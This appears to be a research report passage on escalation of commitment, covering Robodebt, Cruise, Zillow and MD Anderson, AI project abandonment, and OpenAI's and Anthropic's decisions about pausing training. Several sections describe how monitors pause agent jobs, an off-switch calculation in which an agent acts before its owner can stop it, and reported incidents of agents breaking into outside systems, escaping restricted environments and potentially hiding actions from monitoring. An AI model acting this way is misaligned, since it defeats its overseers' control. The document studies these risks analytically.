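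*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room pauses a training job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training, and if it finds a problem it can raise an alert or pause the job. To pause the job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. A pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default.

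The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide to halt. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. If people spend half an hour discussing an alert, the monitor's ability to pause a job by itself may matter more than making the halt a few seconds faster.

A halt of this kind works however much effort the agent has spent, but it only stops the model from producing more text. A program that the agent has already started may keep running, and half-finished changes remain in place. The halt also can't make the agent adopt a new goal, so the user still depends on the model to do that.

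### How past effort could get in the way

The old plan may still fill the agent's context when the user asks for something else. This has the most direct evidence of the ways an agent's past could make it harder to redirect. A record of dead-end searches made most models somewhat less likely to change strategy, and in Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's limits had much less effect after a few turns of the model's own activity. The map example looks similar. But these findings concern the text in the context, so a long plan that took no effort to write might have the same effect. The old plan should interfere less with a request to stop than with a change of goal, because the agent doesn't have to reconcile stopping with its earlier work. If the old plan is the problem, the user could give a fresh agent the new goal and a short list of what the first agent changed.

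A drive to complete the task could affect all three requests. Pressure to finish makes agents break rules more often. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

The off-switch example shows how strong this drive would have to be. Suppose the agent that is 70% confident in its plan also gains 12 from finishing, whether or not the plan is good for the owner. Acting immediately is now worth 4 + 12 = 16, while waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 + 12) = 15.4, so the agent goes ahead. With a bonus of less than 10, it would still wait for an owner who is always right. However, an agent could have such a drive from its first step, and the evidence on completion pressure doesn't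 show that the drive grows with the work already done.

An agent's attachment to its own work would be the closest parallel to human self-justification, but it has the least support. Telling agents that earlier searches were their own made no detectable difference to how often they switched strategy. However, those agents only had to search somewhere else, not delete anything. Asking agents to undo work would be a harder test, particularly if researchers compared agents removing their own code with agents removing identical code written by someone else. Developers can avoid much of the risk by having the harness copy the files before the run starts, so the owner can restore them without the agent's help.

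## Have organisations kept troubled AI and automated systems running?

Some organisations have kept troubled systems running for years after serious warnings, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example. Three American cases are harder to judge. General Motors lost billions on robotaxis before giving up, but it had reasons to continue that were unrelated to past spending. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, spent $62 million on an AI project with weak controls, but that doesn't establish that its managers knew it was failing. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business about two weeks after pausing it.

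A case counts as escalation only if the organisation committed more after the evidence had turned bad, and if its earlier investment explains that decision better than other reasons do. The organisation may have continued because further spending could help show whether the project would work, because stopping could bring lawsuits or political damage, because the evidence was unclear, or because a competitor might have been about to take the market.

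The cost of escalation is only what an organisation spent after the point where it should have stopped, so a large total loss doesn't by itself show escalation.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government programme that tried to recover welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2020. It used automated income averaging, not machine learning. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes Anton van den Hengel, director of an AI research centre in Adelaide, describing the scheme as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. The scheme is still relevant to AI because officials had to decide whether to switch off an automated system that was making mistakes about many people.

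According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show they had not under-reported their income, or the government would demand money back.

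Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads their annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. They therefore appear to have hidden $13,000 over the 13 fortnights when they had no work.

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The warnings below come mainly from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the inquiry's findings. The date of the first warning comes from LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

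| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with welfare law | Social Services | No sign that it told Human Services at the time |
| 2014 | Just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation | Human Services | Kept developing the scheme |
| January 2015 | Social Services objected that the plan needed new legislation | Human Services | Removed references to averaging from its draft brief |
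| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | Human Services managers | Dropped a written brief to the department's head |
| January 2017 | A compliance officer emailed her concerns | Head of Human Services | Failed to engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal found that averaged tax data could not prove a debt | Human Services lawyers | Did not appeal, but kept averaging in other cases |
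| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Head of Human Services | Never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services | Paid for the advice but never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects | Head of Human Services | Took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
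| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging broke welfare law | Human Services' successor agency | Told the minister five weeks later |

The first three warnings came before ministers approved the scheme in March 2015. Approving it was a bad decision but not escalation, because the government had little investment to protect. The ministers also lacked the main facts. The proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

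Early 2017 is a better test of escalation because the online system had been running for six months, many people were complaining, and the government was counting on the savings for its budget. Human Services paused the system that January. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the inquiry concluded that the government should then have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. Instead, the government chose to "double down" and attacked its critics in the media.

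The government kept the averaging method but made some changes to how it was used. It added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, and for about six months it suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not completed a review. Over the next three financial years, it still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts. It also extended the scheme in 2018, when it hired more temporary staff, charged interest on more debts, approved travel bans for some debtors and launched a new version.

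By then the results had worsened. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, compared with about 52% under the revised scheme. Better checks could explain the fall, but if so, many of the earlier debts were probably wrong.

Officials and ministers offered several defences. Human Services maintained that averaging was a long-standing practice, used only as a last resort. The department had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement or other evidence that their income had been steady. The inquiry accepted that the minister responsible in 2017 believed the Cabinet's decision bound him to continue, but noted that he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a senior colleague.

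Supporters also cited an April 2017 report by the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, as evidence that the scheme was lawful. But the Ombudsman had relied heavily on an assurance from Social Services, and the inquiry found that officials had misled his office about the earlier legal advice.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it. It found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues in 2015, and another by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former head of Human Services, whom the inquiry had severely criticised.

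Robodebt meets the first condition for escalation, because the evidence was clearly bad when the government committed more. The second condition is harder to establish, because fear of exposure explains much of what happened. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would have meant refunding people, finding other savings for the budget and explaining why nobody had acted on the 2014 advice. The inquiry inferred that Human Services' chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because she knew that senior executives did not want it.

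This fear was itself a result of the earlier commitment, because each unlawful debt added to the refunds the government would owe if it stopped. The government as a whole had reason to stop sooner, since continuing only postponed and increased the refunds, but delay could still be attractive to an official who might have left the post before they were due. That is closer to the economists' account, in which managers benefit at the owners' expense, than to a sunk cost effect.

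Some of the people who kept the scheme going did not know what was wrong with it. The Department of Human Services told the minister who took over in December 2017 that the scheme's legal basis was sound, so his decision to continue was partly a misjudgement. The inquiry still faulted him for not checking this.

Two court cases in 2019 finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. It tried to prevent a ruling on averaging in the first case, but officials preparing for that case sought the Solicitor-General's opinion. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and it closed the scheme in June 2020.

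Robodebt saved about A$406 million of a planned A$4.77 billion, but cost about A$971 million to run and wind up. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

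### MD Anderson and Watson

MD Anderson and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013, a system meant to use IBM's Watson software to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia. Doctors could use the results to advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

MD Anderson shelved its IBM Watson project in late 2016. The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review.

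The university's auditors found that the centre had skirted the university's purchasing rules when it bought the system, as The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports. Lynda Chin, a senior scientist, was in charge of the project and set up the agreements with IBM and with PwC, which was to write a business plan. Most of the agreements didn't go through a competitive process, according to a news article reposted by MacSurfer. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes the auditors' finding that the project "was not approved through established IT governance". It also notes that Chin was married to the centre's president, which could have made it awkward for colleagues to object.

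These are serious failures of control, but they don't establish escalation. To establish it, we would need to know when tests of the software went badly, who saw the results, and what the centre agreed to pay afterwards. A review of purchasing procedures isn't designed to find this out. The managers might have ignored bad results, or they might never have asked for the results they needed to decide whether to continue.

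Honest uncertainty is a plausible alternative explanation. In 2013 it was hard to know whether software like Watson could give useful advice about cancer, and paying for a trial was one way to find out. But a trial is useful only if someone looks at the results before paying for the next stage. Bypassing the usual approval process removed one opportunity for someone outside the project to review them.

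The centre said the project was on hold, and it was looking for contractors that might replace IBM. This could be a sensible response to a supplier that had not delivered, or a way of continuing a failed idea under a new contract. Chin had left in 2015 for a post elsewhere in the university system, so the project outlasted her leadership by about a year.

### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors bought the self-driving car company Cruise in 2016. At its height, Cruise ran robotaxis in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix. It had operating losses of more than $10 billion and brought in less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

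Reports differ on how much of the money came from General Motors. Silicon UK gives a total investment of $2.4 billion, while Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*, puts General Motors' funding at more than $10 billion. The figures may cover different things, since General Motors owned about 90% of Cruise and other shareholders had also invested.

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco. General Motors still put new money into Cruise in June 2024, but six months later it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to a headline accompanying AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

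The evidence was therefore worse when General Motors made its last investment in Cruise than it had been a year earlier, though it is less clear that it was bad enough to justify stopping. The crash and the false account of it were reasons to doubt Cruise's management and its standing with regulators. The financial losses were a weaker reason for doubt, because a robotaxi company has to pay for years of development before it can earn much.

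The possible reward was also very large. If, to use invented figures, another $1 billion would settle whether Cruise could become a business worth $30 billion, spending it would be worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 3%. Outsiders can't easily show that a company's estimate should have been 2% instead of 5%, so escalation is hard to prove in projects of this kind. Managers can also easily use the same reasoning to justify almost any further spending.

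Competition complicates the decision further. When General Motors withdrew, its rival Waymo was expanding into more cities and Tesla was planning to start a robotaxi business, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Waymo's progress raised p in the decision rule by making it more likely that robotaxis could work, but it also lowered V because Cruise would have to share the market with a stronger rival. Arkes and Blumer's imaginary airline company faced a similar problem when another firm began selling a better plane.

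GM (2024) said it withdrew because of the time and money needed to expand the business and the increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. These reasons all concern the future, as the decision rule requires, but a press release written after the decision can't show how the directors reached it. GM also planned to move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for ordinary cars, so some of the past investment might still be useful.

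At $1 billion a year, General Motors would have saved roughly $500 million by withdrawing from Cruise in June 2024 instead of December. That is about a twentieth of Cruise's total losses of $10 billion. Escalation could account for most of those losses only if General Motors should have stopped years before the crash.

### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to price homes that it bought, renovated and resold. In 2019 its chief executive, Rich Barton, publicly vowed to prove doubters wrong about the economics of the business, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. A public promise like this is often thought to make quitting harder.

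In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced plans to close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

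Zillow had already stopped signing new contracts when it bought homes at an expected loss, so these purchases must have come largely from contracts signed before the pause. Breaking those contracts would presumably have had its own drawbacks. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company is honouring its contracts or escalating its commitment.

It is also hard to show that Zillow knew it was overpaying while it was still signing contracts. A home bought in July may not sell until months later, so a pricing mistake takes time to appear in the sales figures. Meanwhile, revenue from the business had grown by 531% in a year, to $1.17 billion. Rapid growth can hide such mistakes because the latest and worst purchases have not yet been sold.

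Barton's explanation was that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected, and that expanding the business would make its earnings too volatile. The October explanation had been about renovations. Either Zillow learned about the pricing problem in the two weeks between these explanations, or the first one was incomplete. If managers already knew about the problem in October, they still stopped buying homes before they admitted it.

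Zillow's exit was fast, but also easier than most. The company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and Barton said that the programme served only a small portion of Zillow's customers. Staff lost their jobs, but closing the programme didn't threaten the company's survival, whereas cancelling the Shoreham nuclear plant could have bankrupted its owner.

### What kept the projects going

The table applies the two conditions to each case.

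| Case | Was the evidence already bad when more was committed? | Strongest rival explanation | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, by early 2017 | Legal and political exposure | Court challenges and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| MD Anderson | Not established | Honest uncertainty and weak controls | The centre shelved it after its leader had left |
| Cruise | Worse than before, but not decisive | A small chance of a very large business | The cost of expanding, and competition |
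| Zillow Offers | Not clearly, until just before the exit | Slow feedback and existing contracts | Losses and unpredictable prices |

The original sponsors' responsibility for these projects explains less of the escalation than one might expect. If people escalate mainly to justify their own decisions, sponsors should keep their projects going and new leaders should end them. But Barton closed the business he had vowed to defend, and Mary Barra, the chief executive who had championed robotaxis at General Motors, was still in charge when the company gave them up. Robodebt continued for two years after Human Services got a new head, who had played no part in designing it.

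The change at Human Services was a weak test, however, because others who had defended the scheme stayed. The department's chief lawyer assured the new head that its legal position was strong. The previous head had moved to Social Services, the department that received the law firm's draft advice in 2018. The inquiry thought the official who had requested the advice must have realised it would be highly problematic for her. Replacing one person may not help if the new leader depends on the old team for information.

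Public promises also varied in their effect, and seem to matter more when other plans depend on them than when they only put someone's reputation at stake. Zillow's promise was about its own business, and it could break it by accepting a loss and a fall in its share price. The government's plan for a balanced budget included the savings from Robodebt, so ministers who gave up the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere.

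Contracts had the clearest effect at Zillow, where they explain why the company kept buying homes after it decided to stop. At MD Anderson, by contrast, leaders made agreements with too little outside scrutiny, so people had fewer occasions to ask whether the next agreement was worth signing.

The cases differ most clearly in the feedback each organisation faced. Zillow could not dispute the prices buyers would pay for its houses, and it had to report its losses to investors. General Motors could see its competitors' cars on the road. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials removed awkward facts from briefings, left legal advice in draft and told ministers that the scheme was sound. The tribunal's decisions were not published, so most people who received a debt notice couldn't learn that others had successfully challenged theirs.

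It also matters who bears the cost of a mistake. Zillow lost its own money when it paid too much for a house, but when Robodebt calculated a debt wrongly, a welfare recipient lost the money and the department recorded a saving. The error therefore looked like success until a court or a lawyer intervened. An organisation that uses an automated system to make decisions about other people can mistake errors for success in the same way, even if nobody hides anything.

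Of Staw and Ross's four groups of causes, mainly the social and organisational ones were keeping Robodebt running by 2017. Project economics can explain much of what happened at Cruise and Zillow. None of the cases gives good evidence that people continued simply because they had already spent the money.

### Why these cases can't show how common escalation is

People know about these projects because they failed. A system that recovers after a bad start doesn't prompt a public inquiry, and a company that quietly cancels a project after its first poor test rarely attracts much attention. Looking only at famous failures may therefore make escalation seem more common, and persistence more foolish, than they are.

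Suppose 100 organisations receive a serious warning about an AI system. Sixty stop running it and 40 continue. Of those 40, 25 fix the problem and 15 fail publicly. Someone who studies only the 15 public failures will find that every one continued after a warning, but will miss that most organisations stopped and that most of those that continued fixed the problem.

Investigators who know how a project ended can also give its early warnings too much weight. Large projects usually have critics, and a successful project's files may contain equally worrying emails that nobody has had a reason to read. This matters less for Robodebt, where the warnings included specific legal advice and the department's own finding that averaging nearly always gave a different answer. It matters more for Cruise, because many people doubted that robotaxis would ever make money, whether Cruise or its competitors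 ran them.

Including Zillow doesn't solve the problem, because its business also failed and is well known for that reason. To make a fair estimate, researchers would need to choose a group of projects before anyone knew how they would turn out, record when bad news about each one arrived, and follow them all to the end. Even then, someone would have to judge whether stopping was right, because abandonment rates only show how often organisations stop.

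## Do companies stop AI projects when the evidence turns against them?

Surveys show that companies often abandon AI projects, which counts against the idea that they generally keep funding failing ones. But the surveys don't record when the evidence turned against a project or what the company funded next, so they can't show whether companies stop in time. Two AI developers have also had to decide whether to stop work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, while Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause. Competition and expected benefits explain these choices at least as well as past investment does.

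### What the surveys count

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research company, surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe in 2025. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That figure could include firms that dropped only a few small trials and kept the rest of their projects.

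The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The forecast isn't evidence that any company has stopped a project.

In May and June, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* reports that only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. If both figures describe the same group, at least 23% expected more investment but did not report any gain in profit from AI.

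That could be escalation, but there are other explanations. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, and some organisations with no overall effect on profit had still saved money in particular departments, so managers might reasonably expect profits to follow. Other managers may not know whether AI is paying off because their organisations don't measure its results, in which case they can keep spending without ignoring bad news. The 6% of respondents with the best results were twice as likely as the rest to say that their organisation had a defined way of measuring AI's impact.

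Spending plans also follow results to some extent. More than half of the respondents with the best results expected to raise AI investment by at least 10%, compared with 36% of the others. But the group with the best results had only 92 respondents, and many of the people surveyed were senior executives who may have sponsored the projects they were judging.

The survey also gives some evidence that respondents misjudged AI's prospects. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, but 39% expected a reduction in the following year. The new forecast may be more accurate, since AI has improved. If it isn't, companies could keep investing because they repeatedly overestimate what AI will do in the next year, not because of what they have already spent.

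Companies can also cut back on AI without abandoning projects. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. TechRadar's opinion article *The cost of being half-hearted in AI* describes how Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months. Uber had ranked teams by how much they used AI tools, which rewarded use whether or not it helped. It later capped usage. The article is by the head of a technology company that promotes its own method for getting returns from AI. It also cites Forrester research as finding that companies are deferring about 25% of planned AI spending to 2027, but Forrester originally published that figure as a prediction.

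### Why abandonment rates don't settle the question

Forty-two percent of companies dropped most of their AI initiatives, which would be unlikely if most companies escalated most of the time. But the abandonment rate doesn't measure how long each company waited before doing so.

Suppose two companies each start ten trials, and four fail their first proper test. One company stops those four immediately. The other spends another $1 million on each before giving up. Both report abandoning 40% of their trials, but the second has spent an extra $4 million. If the first test was good enough evidence to stop, that money was wasted. A survey could detect the difference only if it recorded when each test took place, what the result was, and how much the company spent afterwards.

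Most abandoned initiatives may also have been easy to abandon. Few jobs depend on a three-month trial, and nobody has promised its savings to investors or voters. The social and organisational pressures that kept Robodebt running have had little time to develop. High abandonment rates among trials are therefore weak evidence that organisations would abandon systems they have relied on for years.

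A company can also abandon individual projects while escalating its commitment to AI as a whole. It might cancel a disappointing chatbot and put the money into an agent, then cancel the agent and buy another AI product. A survey would count two abandoned projects, even if the company was still funding a wider plan that was failing.

Some of these decisions to stop may be mistakes. Unclear goals don't necessarily mean a project would fail, so a company that stops for that reason may abandon a valuable project because nobody had worked out how to judge it.

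### OpenAI's pauses

The evidence against an AI developer's project may be that the model is dangerous, even if it is likely to make money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's first pause in training. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

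Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the model behaved as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems.

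OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring an activity increased the computing it needed by about 20%.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the model's release.

Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws the agents found. Training resumed without internet access.

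During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would change the default so that a team needs a reason to continue, whereas most agents' harnesses move to the next step unless something stops them.

The pauses show that a large developer can interrupt expensive work at short notice, though it may not always react promptly. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

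Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether OpenAI was right to resume. The September incident came only weeks after the company announced stronger controls on internet access, which it was still introducing at the time. BNN Bloomberg reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

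A pause, like a trial, is more useful if the company might still cancel the project afterwards. OpenAI did not cancel Astra after either pause. The new safeguards may have been good enough, or the company may have been determined to release the model whatever it found. Outsiders could more easily tell which explanation is right if OpenAI had said in advance which results would make it cancel.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

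Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, linked levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, implicitly required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than the company could put the necessary safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly on the grounds that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

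Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

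A stopping rule isn't much use if nobody can tell when it applies, but this problem alone didn't require Anthropic to drop the commitment. The company could treat an unclear result as a reason for caution, as it says it had already done when it introduced safeguards without being sure a model needed them. The argument for removing the commitment therefore depends mostly on what would happen if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't.

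Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI developer worthless.

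Williams and Freund were more positive overall. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of what it would do to a promise it might not keep. Earlier versions of the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked similar ones. The old rule also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, although Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself.

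### Past investment or rivalry?

A company that is escalating its commitment would be likely to withdraw a stopping rule as the rule's conditions came closer to being met. Anthropic says its models had clearly approached some thresholds. But a company with no past investment could also have withdrawn the rule if it had the same model and rivals.

Suppose a developer judges that continuing is worth −2 to the world because of the risks. It should stop if stopping is worth zero, but continuing is better if stopping would let a less careful company take the lead, an outcome worth −5. Rivalry has lowered A, the value of the alternative in the decision rule, and past spending plays no part. The weak point is the −5, because the developer estimates it and earns money if the answer favours continuing.

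If developers press on because of rivalry, they should be more willing to pause when they are far ahead or when their rivals are equally careful. If they press on because of past investment, their rivals' behaviour should matter less. Anthropic's new policy fits the first prediction. It commits the company to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. But this is a promise about the future, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

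OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop for about two weeks without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's argument concerns pauses that could last much longer and cause a company to lose its position, so OpenAI's pauses don't refute it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action among leading developers, and for government measures, to control the pace of development. After OpenAI's first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

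Companies' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, because "our rivals would overtake us" is easier to defend in public than "we have spent too much to stop". A better test would compare developers with similar models and rivals but different amounts of past spending, but there are too few leading developers and too few pauses to do this. Past investment may have influenced both companies, but their actions can be explained without it.

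### Spending on computing

The same caution applies to spending on data centres and AI chips. The five largest cloud computing companies were on course to invest more than $650 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). The article argues that spending on this scale makes sense only if their customers eventually become more productive. In late November, Reuters reported a warning from the Bank of England that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

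Large spending with uncertain returns isn't escalation by itself. When The Next Web published its figures, demand was still rising quickly, and Google's cloud business was growing by 63%. But borrowing could make it harder to stop later. A company with large debts and half-finished data centres might find cancellation as dangerous as the owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant did.

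## What gets people and organisations to withdraw from a failing project?

In experiments on business decisions, people have been most willing to drop a failing project when someone else had set a stopping rule in advance, or when a new person took over the decision. Neither measure removes the tendency to carry on, and some other remedies failed when researchers retested them. Organisations also need something to switch to. Denver, for example, could open its new airport only after it had built a simpler alternative to its automated baggage system, which didn't work.

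### Targets, accountability and information

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways to reduce how much people invest after bad results. The table draws on a summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix).

| Measure | What it involved | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Decision-makers set minimum results, below which they would change policy | Lower |
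| Less threat | Reducing worries about having to justify the first decision | Lower |
| Judging the process | Telling people they would be evaluated on how they decided | Lower |
| Judging the outcome | Telling people they would be evaluated on how their first investment turned out | Higher |
| Thorough analysis | Writing out the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction |
| Decisions as a sign of ability | Telling people that their decisions reliably show how able they are | No reduction |

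These results are consistent with self-justification. People judged on how their first investment turns out have a reason to try to rescue it, while people judged on how they make decisions can get credit for stopping. Writing out the arguments may not help because someone who wants to continue can easily find reasons to.

The findings on accountability have not replicated well. Two later experiments, one very close to the original and the other with a stronger manipulation and a larger sample, found no effect of either kind of accountability. But Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people escalated less if they knew before deciding that they would have to answer to an unknown audience. Reviewing how managers reach their decisions may therefore help, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it.

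Better information has also had mixed results. Pala and colleagues asked students to act as a supermarket director who had backed a discounting strategy that then did badly. The students could invest up to €1 million more in it. They invested €624,000 on average without help, €489,000 with a list of factors affecting the business, and €433,000 with a diagram of how those factors influence each other. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the results cover only 116 of the 168 students. Any reduction may also have come from students judging the strategy's prospects more accurately, rather than from weaker commitment to the earlier decision.

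### Who sets the rule and who decides

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested whether senior executives, who have more experience of such decisions than students, would continue with a new product that was failing after its launch. Some received better information, which emphasised either the uncertainty and possible bad outcomes or the other uses for the money. Others committed themselves at launch to a stopping rule, either their own or one set for them. In a fifth version, a new person decided whether to stop.

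Better information and rules that the executives wrote themselves did little to get them to withdraw. The new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by the preset rule. Even so, commitment to the failing product stayed higher than in the control condition. According to Pala and colleagues, the researchers concluded that managers distort information to justify their commitment, so the procedures that work are those that depend least on how managers interpret it.

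The result for self-written rules conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that minimum targets help. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so there may be no single explanation. But other evidence also favours rules from outside. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, lists a pair of experiments with 208 people in which escalation was highest for goals people had set themselves, lower for goals assigned to them, and lowest for goals they had inherited. An organisation that can rewrite its own rule when the rule starts to constrain it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, is closer to the executives with self-written rules than to those with preset ones.

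Bringing in a new decision-maker can help end a failing project, but it may also reduce support for a successful one. In the online replication of Staw's experiment by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had inherited the first decision gave the chosen division less than people who had made it, whether the division was failing or doing well. Newcomers may simply be less enthusiastic about the project.

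Barton, Dunegan and colleagues (1989) tested two of Staw and Ross's recommendations in a working organisation. They found support, under some conditions, for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones, but none for reducing the risk of project failure. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, question whether changing the decision-maker is always necessary. They studied "real options", where a company invests in stages and can choose to stop between them. A company that plans from the start to reconsider its investment may have less need for a new decision-maker.

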